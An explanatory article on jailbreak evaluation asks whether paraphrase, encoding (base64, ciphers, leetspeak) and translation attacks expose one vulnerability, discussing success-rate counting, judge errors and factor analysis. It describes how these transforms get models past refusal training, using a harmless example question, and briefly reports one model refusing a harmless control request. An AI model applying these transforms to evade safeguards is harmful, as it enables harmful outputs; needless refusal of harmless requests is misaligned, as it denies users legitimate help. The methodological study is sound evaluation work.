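# Do paraphrase, encoding and translation of attack prompts measure the same vulnerability in language models?

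## The transforms and how their success is counted

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict text from a vast body of writing, and some of what it learns could help a person do harm. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests, which is called refusal training. Human raters or other models compare possible answers to such requests, and the training shifts the model toward refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite this training.

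Safety testers start from a *seed request*, a harmful request in plain words, which a well-trained model usually refuses. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), GPT-4 complied with five of 520 seed requests in English. But someone who wants the answer can ask again in another form. To test whether the refusals hold, testers apply a *transform*, a rule that changes the form of the seed request but keeps what it asks for, and count how often the model complies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests each seed request both plain and transformed, which holds the harmful aim constant while the form varies.

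Tests of attack prompts commonly use three families of transform, which are paraphrase, encoding and translation. Testers often average the results into one score for a model. That makes sense if all three families probe the same weakness, but if they probe several, the average doesn't show which one a model has.

### One sentence, eight transforms

The table puts a harmless question, "How do I bake bread?", through eight transforms.

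| Transform | Result | What it keeps | What it demands of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewording | What are the steps for baking bread? | The meaning | Ordinary reading |
| Persuasive rewriting | Doctors recommend home-made bread and I teach a class on it, so please explain how to bake it. | The request, with reasons added | Ordinary reading, plus a response to the reasons |
| Misspelling | How do I bkae braed? | Word order and most letters | Seeing past typing errors |
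| Leetspeak | H0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d? | Word boundaries and rough letter shapes | Reading digits as letters |
| Base64 | SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8= | Every character, exactly | Decoding before any word appears |
| Caesar cipher, shift of three | Krz gr L ednh euhdg? | Word lengths and punctuation; the letters are recoverable | Knowing or finding the shift, then undoing it |
| French | Comment faire du pain ? | The meaning, if the translation is good | A language with plentiful training text |
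| Swahili | Ninawezaje kuoka mkate? | The meaning, if the translation is good | A language with much less training text |

Base64 replaces every three bytes of text with four characters from a fixed set of 64. A Caesar cipher moves each letter a set number of places along the alphabet (thirteen in ROT13), and an Atbash cipher replaces each letter with the one at the same position in the reversed alphabet. A model that can decode these recovers the original text exactly. A model that can't may give a harmless response only because it could not read the request. This is a *comprehension failure*, which can be miscounted as safety.

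Translation has the opposite problem. The words stay readable to anyone who knows the language, but a poor translation can change the meaning. Yong and colleagues saw GPT-4 mistake the word "script", meaning a computer program, for the script of a play. Researchers test translations because safety training is uneven across languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, safety training rarely happens in languages other than English, and where it does, it covers only a handful of widely written ones. Languages with little training text are called "low-resource".

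In this literature, "paraphrase" covers both plain rewording and persuasive rewriting. Plain rewording keeps the meaning and adds no argument, role or story. Persuasive rewriting adds a reason to comply or an appeal to authority, so it changes the prompt's content as well as its wording. A model might refuse plainly reworded requests but comply with persuasive ones, and a single paraphrase score would not show the difference.

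Leetspeak is also hard to classify. It changes a few characters per word, as misspelling does, but follows a fixed rule, as a cipher does, so a tester could count it as either rewording or encoding.

Published classifications group these transforms differently. According to a comparison of attack classifications in *SoK* (2026), the MLCommons taxonomy groups small character edits with local paraphrase and puts encoding elsewhere. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, puts encoded input, foreign languages and synonyms in one class. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups base64 with low-resource languages and puts rewriting in a separate class. So when one of these schemes puts two transforms in the same class, that is not evidence that a model fails on both for the same reason.

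### What a success rate counts

The *baseline rate* is the share of seed requests that a model complies with before any transform. The *attack success rate* is the share that get at least one compliant response after the transform, given a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. The *judge* determines whether a response counts as compliance, and can be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another model with written instructions.

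Across the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% at baseline to 18.65% under attack. Both rates are necessary because a reader who sees only the second will attribute to the attacks failures that plain requests already produced.

Studies also have no standard definition of success. Maple and colleagues found that some count any response without an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt at an answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful aim. They could not reproduce some published success rates, and they give these differing definitions as one cause. Judges also make mistakes, more often on some transforms than on others.

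Then there is the number of attempts. The name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks, but as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, the rate is a share of requests. A request usually counts as broken if any one of the attempts on it works. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

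1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works this through for p = 0.01. With one attempt, the chance of success is 1%. With 90 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, even though the model and the chance of success per attempt are unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate 98% for the 392 attempts that one published attack used.

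The formula is an illustration and should not serve as a correction factor, because some requests are harder than others and many attacks use earlier failures to adjust later attempts. But the effect it describes is real. Nguyen and colleagues submitted 50 unmodified harmful requests to the small open model Llama 2-7B. Their strictest judge scored no responses as compliant when they drew one per request, but it scored at least one success for half of the requests when they drew 100 responses for each.

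Budgets can even reverse a ranking. On another small model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared a rewriting attack with one that sets the request inside a fictional scene. With up to 25 responses for rewriting and one for the fiction, rewriting led by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each at most five responses, the fiction led by 66% to 16%. (They also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack ran, so the response limit may not explain the whole swing.)

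This matters for comparisons between families, because they naturally allow different numbers of attempts. A tester can sample dozens of paraphrases of one request, but base64 has only one output for a given text, and translation offers as many tries as there are languages. Yong and colleagues reported that Zulu, their most effective single language, broke 53% of requests, while at least one of four low-resource languages broke 79%. The second figure is *union coverage*, the share of seed requests broken by at least one of the transforms tried. Comparing it with a single-shot base64 score would mean comparing four tries with one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a matched baseline, in which the unchanged request gets as many attempts as the transformed one.

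### Where the tests came from

The idea that these transforms might expose one weakness appeared early, in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways in which safety training fails. In the first, competing objectives, a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. In the second, mismatched generalization, a model learns to read many more kinds of text than its refusal training covers, so it can understand a request in an unusual form but fail to refuse it. The paper's examples of the second kind included ciphers, leetspeak, synonyms and translation.

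They labelled responses to 32 seed requests by hand. GPT-4 complied with one request in its original form, three in leetspeak, and eleven under a base64 attack that also asked for the answer in base64. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow base64, and 91% of its responses to that attack were neither compliance nor refusal. The sample is small, but the results fit the hypothesis that a transform can work as an attack only if the model can read it.

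Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested ciphers in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. GPT-4 gave sensible, relevant responses to 94% of a sample of English requests written in a Caesar cipher and to 24% in Atbash, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave none in either. On requests about crime, GPT-4's responses to the Caesar cipher were unsafe 73.4% of the time. The researchers had surrounded each enciphered request with instructions and sample exchanges. When they used similar surrounding text but left the request in ordinary English, the figure was 70.9%. Much of the cipher's apparent effect may therefore come from the surrounding text, and a score labelled "encoding" can include a good deal of that text's effect.

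Yong and colleagues introduced translation a few months later, using twelve languages and machine translation in both directions. They also reran the base64 attack on a later version of GPT-4 than Wei and colleagues had used, and it succeeded on one of 520 requests. They suspected that OpenAI had added a defence. If so, that defence did little to stop attacks in Zulu, which would be an early but weak sign that encoding and translation are separate problems. The two studies used different requests, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed.

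The translation result does not hold in general. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations from five model families in ten languages. Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration tested.

Later benchmarks apply many transforms to the same set of requests, which a comparison between families requires. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) applies 20 transforms from all three families to the same 440 seed requests. A 2026 benchmark by Maple and colleagues uses 264 seed requests and 12 attacks.

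### Four meanings of "the same vulnerability"

Two transforms could measure the same vulnerability in the sense that they rank models in the same order, so that the model most vulnerable to translation is also the most vulnerable to base64. Testing this requires each transform's success rate on many models, using the same seed requests, and the correlation between transforms across those models. If the success rates of several transforms rise and fall together, a statistician may infer a *latent factor*, an unobserved property that drives them all. Comparing models by a single robustness score requires at least this agreement in ranking.

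The transforms could also *break the same requests* in one model. Checking this requires a record of which transforms broke each request, because average success rates don't show overlap. Suppose two transforms each break 30% of the requests. Union coverage, the share broken by at least one of them, is 30% if they break the same requests, 51% if they succeed independently, and 60% if they never overlap. A tester who hopes to drop one transform as redundant should check this overlap first.

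In a third sense, the transforms measure the same vulnerability if they work through the same internal cause. Testing this requires access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. One candidate is the *refusal direction*, a direction in those activations whose strength governs whether the model refuses. If paraphrase, encoding and translation all weaken it, and restoring it brings the refusals back in each case, that is strong evidence for a common cause. A correlation between success rates is much weaker evidence, because many causes could produce it.

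Finally, *the same fix* might work against all the transforms. To test this, a developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests in base64, then try it on harmful requests in Swahili and on paraphrases, neither of which was used in the training. The model must also still answer harmless requests in those forms, because a model that refuses everything in Swahili has not learned to recognize harmful requests in that language.

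Transforms can agree in one sense but not in another. Some developers may do more safety work of every kind, in which case models would rank alike under each transform even if each transform exploited a different gap. Two transforms might also work for the same reason but succeed on different requests, because a bad translation garbles some requests that base64 preserves exactly.

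## What one shared vulnerability would predict

Testing whether paraphrase, encoding and translation expose one weakness requires a theory of that weakness whose predictions could turn out false. The best-known candidates are competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues proposed to explain failures of safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these explanations a prominent hypothesis, but says researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

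### Which transforms each explanation covers

Wei and colleagues tested competing objectives, the conflict between following instructions and refusing, by adding instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25% of 32 harmful requests under those instructions and with none when the researchers reversed them, so the content of the instructions mattered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also counts added justifications, such as a claim that the request is for research, as competing objectives. Competing objectives could therefore explain why persuasive rewriting works, but not why plain rewording would, because it adds nothing that competes with refusal.

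Mismatched generalization is a gap in what the refusal training covered. GPT-4 probably learned base64 during its general training, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in base64. Wei and colleagues also list synonyms and translation under mismatched generalization, so by their account plain rewording, encoding and translation share one explanation, while persuasive rewriting has another.

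But two transforms can work for the same reason without exposing the same vulnerability. One developer might include many harmful requests in Swahili and none in base64 in its safety training, while another does the reverse. Both models would show mismatched generalization, but on different transforms, so a model's Swahili score would not predict its base64 score. The transforms would share one vulnerability only if some models generalized their refusals to unfamiliar forms better than others did, whatever the form.

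Both explanations can apply to the same real attack. GPT-4 complied with three of the 32 requests when only the request was in base64, two when only the answer had to be in base64, and eleven when both were. Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening of a partly decoded answer influences whether the model refuses, and attacks based on competing objectives also exploit this influence. Their base64 score may therefore measure both weaknesses.

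Results from the same tests hint that a model can be vulnerable to one kind of attack without being equally vulnerable to another, though two models are too few to settle the question. Claude v1.3 refused every request under the role-play attacks, which rely on competing objectives, but complied with 12 of 32 under the base64 attack. GPT-4, by contrast, complied with 24 under the most effective role-play attack, more than twice its base64 total. Claude also refused a harmless control request in the role-play format, so it may have learned to reject the format itself.

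### What has to happen for an attack to succeed

An attack succeeds only if the model understands the transformed request, does not refuse it, and can produce the answer. The attack success rate for one attempt per request is then a product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(success) = P(understands) × P(does not refuse | understands) × P(can answer | understands and does not refuse)

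Each probability in the formula is conditional on the stages before it, so the stages need not be independent. The formula does assume that a lucky answer to a request the model could not read doesn't count as a success.

Two hypothetical models have the same refusal weakness. Each fails to refuse half of the harmful requests it understands, in any form, but Model A reads Swahili well and base64 badly, and Model B the reverse.

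| Model and transform | Understands | Does not refuse, if it understands | Can answer, if it does not refuse | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, base64 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% |
| A, Swahili | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| B, base64 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% |
| B, Swahili | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% |

Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that A is vulnerable to translation and B to encoding. Across models like these, the two scores would correlate negatively even though every model has the same refusal weakness.

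Differences in reading ability can also make scores on two attacks correlate when the models' refusal weaknesses differ. Suppose Model C understands 20% of requests in either base64 or Swahili, and Model D understands 90%. Of the requests it understands, C fails to refuse 60% in base64 and 30% in Swahili, while D fails to refuse 30% in base64 and 60% in Swahili. If both can answer 80% of the requests they understand and don't refuse, C scores about 10% on base64 and 5% on Swahili, and D scores about 22% and 43%. D looks more vulnerable on both, although it refuses a larger share of the base64 requests it understands than C does.

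In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 complied less often than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo under role-play attacks but more often under base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow. Even within one model, two attacks can succeed equally often but fail in different ways. GPT-4 complied with five of 32 requests both when they were encoded in ROT13 and when their vowels were removed. It refused 26 of the requests without vowels but only seven of those in ROT13, where most of its responses were neither compliance nor refusal.

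The refusal stage can fail in two ways. Let h be the chance that a model recognizes the harm in a request it understands, and r the chance that it refuses once it has recognized the harm. If it refuses for no other reason, the chance that it does not refuse is 1 − h × r. A model with h = 0.6 and r = 0.9 fails to refuse 46% of the time, and so does a model with h = 0.9 and r = 0.6, so success rates alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. Wei and colleagues don't divide the process this way, but mismatched generalization would mainly lower h, and competing objectives would mainly lower r.

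### A single factor and the tetrad condition

Psychologists met the same problem with mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman asked whether a person's results on different tests reflected one general ability, and in the process, as Revelle recounts in *Charles Spearman* (2014), worked out the basic principles of factor analysis. For attack prompts, the models take the place of the people and the transforms take the place of the tests. The one-factor model is

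score = loading × factor + error

The factor is the model's general vulnerability, which can't be observed directly. Each transform has its own loading, which is how strongly the transform's score depends on the factor. The error includes chance variation and everything specific to that transform.

Suppose a researcher rescales the scores so that each transform has a standard deviation of 1 across models, and the errors of different transforms are unrelated. The correlation between two transforms is then the product of their loadings, so r12 = loading 1 × loading 2. If all the loadings are positive, all the correlations must be positive too. With four transforms there is a stricter prediction, the tetrad condition:

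r12 × r34 = r13 × r24 = r14 × r23

Each product contains all four loadings exactly once, so the three products have to be equal.

For example, suppose plain rewording has a loading of 0.9, base64 0.8, a Caesar cipher 0.7 and Swahili 0.6. Rewording and base64 then correlate at 0.72, and Caesar and Swahili at 0.42, so the product of the two correlations is about 0.30. Pairing rewording with Caesar (0.63) and base64 with Swahili (0.48) also gives 0.30. Now suppose some models are especially bad at refusing encoded text, which raises the correlation between base64 and Caesar from 0.56 to 0.75. Multiplying that by the correlation between rewording and Swahili (0.54) gives about 0.41, while the other two products stay at 0.30. All the correlations are still positive, but one factor no longer explains them, and the unequal product points to the pair with something extra in common.

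The tetrad test needs at least four transforms. Three transforms give only three correlations, and a researcher can match almost any three positive correlations by choosing three loadings. A benchmark that publishes one average each for paraphrase, encoding and translation therefore has too few transforms for the test.

If the condition fails, a general vulnerability may still exist. Thurstone argued in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) that failure means only that the scores need more than one common factor, one of which may still be general. He also noticed that researchers could make the condition hold by dropping the tests that didn't fit. A benchmark of five similar ciphers might likewise fit one factor well, but that factor would reflect a weakness to ciphers rather than a general vulnerability.

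Passing is also weak evidence of a common cause. *Constructs and Latent Variables in Psychometrics*, a textbook chapter, points out that different causal structures can imply the same tetrads. One alternative to a common cause is a network, in which the measured variables affect each other directly. For instance, a model that decodes ROT13 imperfectly ends up with a misspelled request, so a weakness to misspelling could raise its cipher score without any general vulnerability. The chapter also warns against treating principal component analysis as a test of a common cause. That method compresses several scores into weighted sums and produces a first component whether or not the scores share an unobserved cause.

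The one-factor model is also hard to reconcile with the stages described above. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, with separate terms for reading, refusing and answering. If models differ in both reading ability and refusal weakness, explaining their scores will usually take at least two factors, even if a single refusal weakness applies to every transform. A failed tetrad test on raw success rates therefore doesn't rule out a shared refusal weakness. A fairer test would measure how often models fail to refuse requests they demonstrably understand.

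### General and family factors

Between one factor and no connection at all there are intermediate possibilities. In a *correlated-factors model*, each family of transforms has its own factor, and the factors may correlate. Models bad at refusing ciphers might tend to be bad at refusing translations as well, though a reader would still need both scores. A *bifactor model* has one general factor that affects every transform, plus a separate factor for each family:

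score = general loading × general factor + family loading × family factor + error

The family factors here account only for variation in the scores that the general factor does not explain, so they do not correlate with it or with each other. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* (Dunn and McCray, 2020) compares these models on English tests, where examiners want both an overall score and separate scores for skills such as reading and speaking. It also describes a *higher-order model*, in which the general factor affects the family factors, which in turn affect the scores.

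If every transform has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on its family's factor, two transforms from different families correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and two from the same family at 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.61. But a correlated-factors model with no general factor gives the same correlations if each transform has a loading of about 0.78 on its family's factor and the family factors correlate at 0.59.

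This ambiguity is hard to resolve with only three families, because a general factor can nearly always explain the three correlations between the family factors, for the same reason that three scores can't test the one-factor model. The data can still show how much separate family scores add. They add little if correlations within families barely exceed those between families, but if the correlations within families are much higher, a single score misses differences between families.

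Dunn and McCray advise against choosing between such models on statistical fit alone, since the same data often fit both a one-factor and a several-factor model. They also cite tests on which skills did not group as the designers had labelled them. In one, reading, listening, and vocabulary and grammar formed a single factor, separate from speaking and writing. Transforms could also group differently from their labels. Leetspeak might group with misspelling rather than with base64, or persuasive rewriting might be separate from all the others, and an analysis that fixed the three families in advance could miss this.

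### How noise hides a connection

A weak correlation might mean that two transforms exploit different weaknesses, or only that the scores are noisy. Classical test theory, which *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* sets out, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance across models that comes from true differences between them. Random error widens the spread of both scores but adds nothing to the way they vary together, so the correlation shrinks:

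observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If two transforms measured exactly the same thing and their scores had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the scores would correlate at only about 0.65, the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Someone who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that the transforms measure different things.

Reliability depends on the number of requests and on how much the models differ. Suppose the models' true success rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each model receives 100 requests once each, and the results are independent, chance adds a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The reliability is then 25 / (25 + 21), or 0.54. With 400 requests it rises to 0.83. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 requests would give a reliability of 0.91. Similar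 models can therefore produce weak correlations simply because their true rates differ so little.

*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that increasing the number of observations does not remove the gap between the observed and true correlation. Testing more models therefore gives a more precise estimate of the weakened correlation. To make the scores more reliable, each model needs more requests or repeated runs.

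A researcher who knows the reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of their product. An observed 0.45 in the example above becomes about 0.69, so noise explains part of the shortfall from 1 but not all of it. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this correction does not improve the measurements, and that corrected values aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones or suitable for significance tests. The correction can also give values above 1, which Schumacker reports as 1.

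The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which may not hold for benchmarks that apply every transform to the same seed requests. If a model happens to treat those particular requests as harmless, its scores will rise under every transform. The observed correlation may then be too high, and correcting it for noise would raise it further.

### A score as a symptom or a sum

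The tests so far treat success under each transform as an effect of one underlying vulnerability. A score that combines such effects is called *reflective*, because each item reflects a common cause. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* gives the example of life satisfaction, which makes a person agree with several statements about how good their life is. If the items in a reflective score don't correlate, something is wrong with the measure.

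In a *formative* score, by contrast, the items make up the total. Socioeconomic status is a common example, built from things such as income, education and occupation. Using it doesn't require assuming that an unseen status causes a person's income. The items need not correlate, so weak correlations between them don't count against the total.

An average over base64, Swahili and plain rewording is reflective if it is meant to estimate one general vulnerability, and the scores on the three transforms then need to correlate. It is formative if it is meant to measure exposure to a stated mixture of attacks. A formative average can be meaningful even if the three scores are uncorrelated, but the choice of transforms and their weights defines what it measures. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, writes that leaving out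 part of a formative total can redefine it, whereas dropping one reflective item may only make the score less reliable. Removing Swahili because it correlates poorly with the rest may therefore improve a reflective score, but it may also leave a formative score no longer measuring the intended mixture. Kruasom adds that good statistical fit cannot establish which kind a score is, so the tester has to decide from the purpose of the score.

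### Separating the vulnerability from the test

Reliable scores might correlate strongly just because of how they were collected. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test score as a product of both the trait it is supposed to measure and the method used to measure it. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations.

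In one of their examples, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28, but correcting for the reliability of both measures raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27. Much of the agreement between the ratings apparently came from the raters, who may have judged a child as generally good or bad.

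An automated judge can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate is

true positive rate × a + false positive rate × (1 − a)

where a is the true chance of success, the true positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and the false positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its errors fall differently, it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. They also cite a finding that judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. If a judge misreads a model's style in this way under every transform, that model's scores will all rise together, and the transforms will seem to share a vulnerability.

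To apply Campbell and Fiske's method, a researcher could treat weakness to encoding and weakness to translation as the traits, and two benchmarks with different requests and judges as the methods. Their four criteria then become:

1. Encoding scores from the two benchmarks correlate substantially.
2. They correlate more than the encoding score from one benchmark does with the translation score from the other.
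3. They also correlate more than encoding and translation scores do within one benchmark.
4. The pattern of correlations between families is similar in both benchmarks.

Meeting the first criterion is *convergent* evidence that the encoding scores measure something stable. Meeting the other three is *discriminant* evidence that it differs from what the translation scores measure. If both scores measure one vulnerability, the first criterion should hold and the second should fail, because swapping encoding for translation would make no difference.

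Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the question, as Campbell and Fiske acknowledged. Someone studying how well a model refuses requests about weapons could treat the type of harm as the trait and base64 as one of several methods. The effect of base64 would then be a nuisance, whereas here it is the effect being studied.

The hypotheses now make different predictions, provided that the scores are reliable enough to compare.

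| Hypothesis | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One shared refusal weakness | Among requests that the models understand, failures to refuse correlate as strongly between families as within them | Strong correlations within families and weak ones between them |
| A separate weakness for each family | Strong correlations within families and almost none between them | Clear correlations between families that persist across benchmarks |
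| A general weakness plus family weaknesses | Positive correlations between families and stronger ones within them | No correlation between families, or no drop from within to between |
| Shared reading ability only | Raw scores correlate, but failures to refuse understood requests do not | A correlation that remains after accounting for comprehension |
| Shared requests or judge only | Correlations appear within one benchmark and vanish between benchmarks | Correlations that survive a change of requests and judge |

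Telling these patterns apart takes many models. Maple and colleagues' benchmark has eight, and with that number an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, which fits nearly every row of the table. Even that interval assumes that the models are independent. Several versions from one developer, trained on much the same data, give less information than the same number of unrelated models.

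## Why a harmless response need not mean a safe model

A harmless response to a transformed request is evidence of safety only if the model refused and would have answered a harmless request in the same form. Judges can also make the opposite mistake of counting a useless response as a successful attack. Both problems are more common under some transforms than others, so they can distort a comparison between transforms.

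### One attack with three success rates

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. They scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier fine-tuned on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness gives each response a risk score. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, scores responses using the instructions from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It gives refusals zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are.

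One attack machine-translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the responses back into English. Two others reworded the request, one by repeated rewriting and one by persuasion. The table gives the success rate across the 150 combinations of request and model.

| Form of the request | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions |
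|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Original wording | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the classifier, but the least successful according to Qwen3-30B. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna that the classifier's scoring model had selected and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successes even though they give the attacker no new information.

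By Qwen3-30B's scoring, translated attacks on Vicuna succeeded for 6% of requests, against 24% for the original English, even though translation had four tries per request and the original wording had one. If those scores are roughly right, translation mostly stopped Vicuna from understanding what to do, and the 6% is not evidence that Vicuna refuses harmful requests in Zulu.

The choice of judge also changes which models look alike. Under repeated rewriting, keyword matching gives similar attack success rates for Vicuna (98%) and Qwen3-8B (100%), but with Qwen3-30B as the judge, the rates are 64% and 4%. A researcher who correlated transforms across models could therefore reach different conclusions from the same attacks, depending on the judge.

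The study has no human reference labels, so it can't show how often each judge was wrong. The procedures also chose differently among multiple responses to one request, which may account for some of the gap. The closest thing to a human check is an informal manual review in the separate experiment that drew 100 responses to each unmodified request. It found at least one success for about 42% of requests, compared with 50% for Qwen3-30B and 100% for keyword matching. That favours Qwen3-30B, but the review was subjective and included no translated requests. Llama 2 and Vicuna also date from 2023, so the translation figures are weak evidence of how well current models cope with Zulu or Guarani.

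### How judge errors distort a comparison

In the judge-error formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected rate is TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates and a is the true success rate. Their two equally safe systems scored 60% and 46%, with a true rate of 50% and a judge accuracy of 80% for both. Those figures are enough to work out the judge's errors. With equal numbers of successes and failures, accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so TPR − FPR must be 0.6 for both systems. The reported rate is (TPR + FPR) / 2, so TPR + FPR must be 1.2 for one system and 0.92 for the other. Solving these gives

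0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

The judge records more false successes for one system and misses more real ones for the other. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so a paper that reported only accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen to one model under two transforms. Suppose a model actually complies with 20% of requests whether they are reworded or translated into Swahili, and the judge recognizes 90% of the real successes in each case. The judge also wrongly counts some failed attacks as successes: 5% under rewording, but 40% in Swahili, because many responses just translate the request. The reported rates are then 0.18 + 0.04 = 22% for rewording and 0.18 + 0.32 = 50% for Swahili. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model is much more vulnerable to translation.

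A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 20% for both transforms, but the correction works badly for the transforms that need it most, because the result depends heavily on the estimated false positive rate. If the tester estimated the Swahili false positive rate at 35% instead of 40%, the corrected rate would be 27%, and at 45% it would be 11%.

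Judge errors that vary between models can even reverse a correlation. In the hypothetical table below, each model's true success rate is the same under rewording as under Swahili translation. The judge makes no errors on rewording and misses no real successes in Swahili, but it counts many responses that translate the request instead of answering it as successes. The models that comply least give such responses most often.

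| Model | True rate under both transforms | Swahili failures wrongly counted | Reported rate, rewording | Reported rate, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| F | 20% | 40% | 20% | 52% |
| G | 30% | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| H | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The true rates rank the four models identically, and the reported rates rank them in opposite orders.

Repeated attempts make false positives more likely, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to err, just as it gives the attacker another chance to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% error rate has a 39.5% chance of making at least one such error in 50 independent judgments. At a 10% error rate, the chance of a false success is 10% for a single base64 attempt and 34% for four translations. Union coverage across several languages can therefore rise even if no translation gets a harmful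 answer.

### How often judges are wrong

Checks of judges against human labels have produced very different results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two English-language datasets, of 400 and 330 responses. The best judge, JADES, divides a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one dataset and 95.2% of the other, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes. A version of the StrongREJECT judge came second on both.

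The JailbreakBench judge, which prompts a model for one overall verdict, correctly classified 85.5% of the responses in the smaller dataset. But only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so a judge could score well just by recognizing failures. Only 64.7% of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were real ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results, based on 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. The models received harmful requests both unmodified and under several attacks. When the researchers balanced the harmful and harmless responses, four common judges did only slightly better than chance on average. On responses to unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, an attack that tries many randomly misspelled copies of a request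 had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from which responses people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. But the smaller of Mu's datasets also excludes refusals, and the best judges still did well on it, so the models and attacks probably matter too. Neither study tested judges on translated responses. A judge with 95% accuracy in English may do much worse on text that has been machine-translated twice.

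Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they can make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously for some types of request but were wrong.

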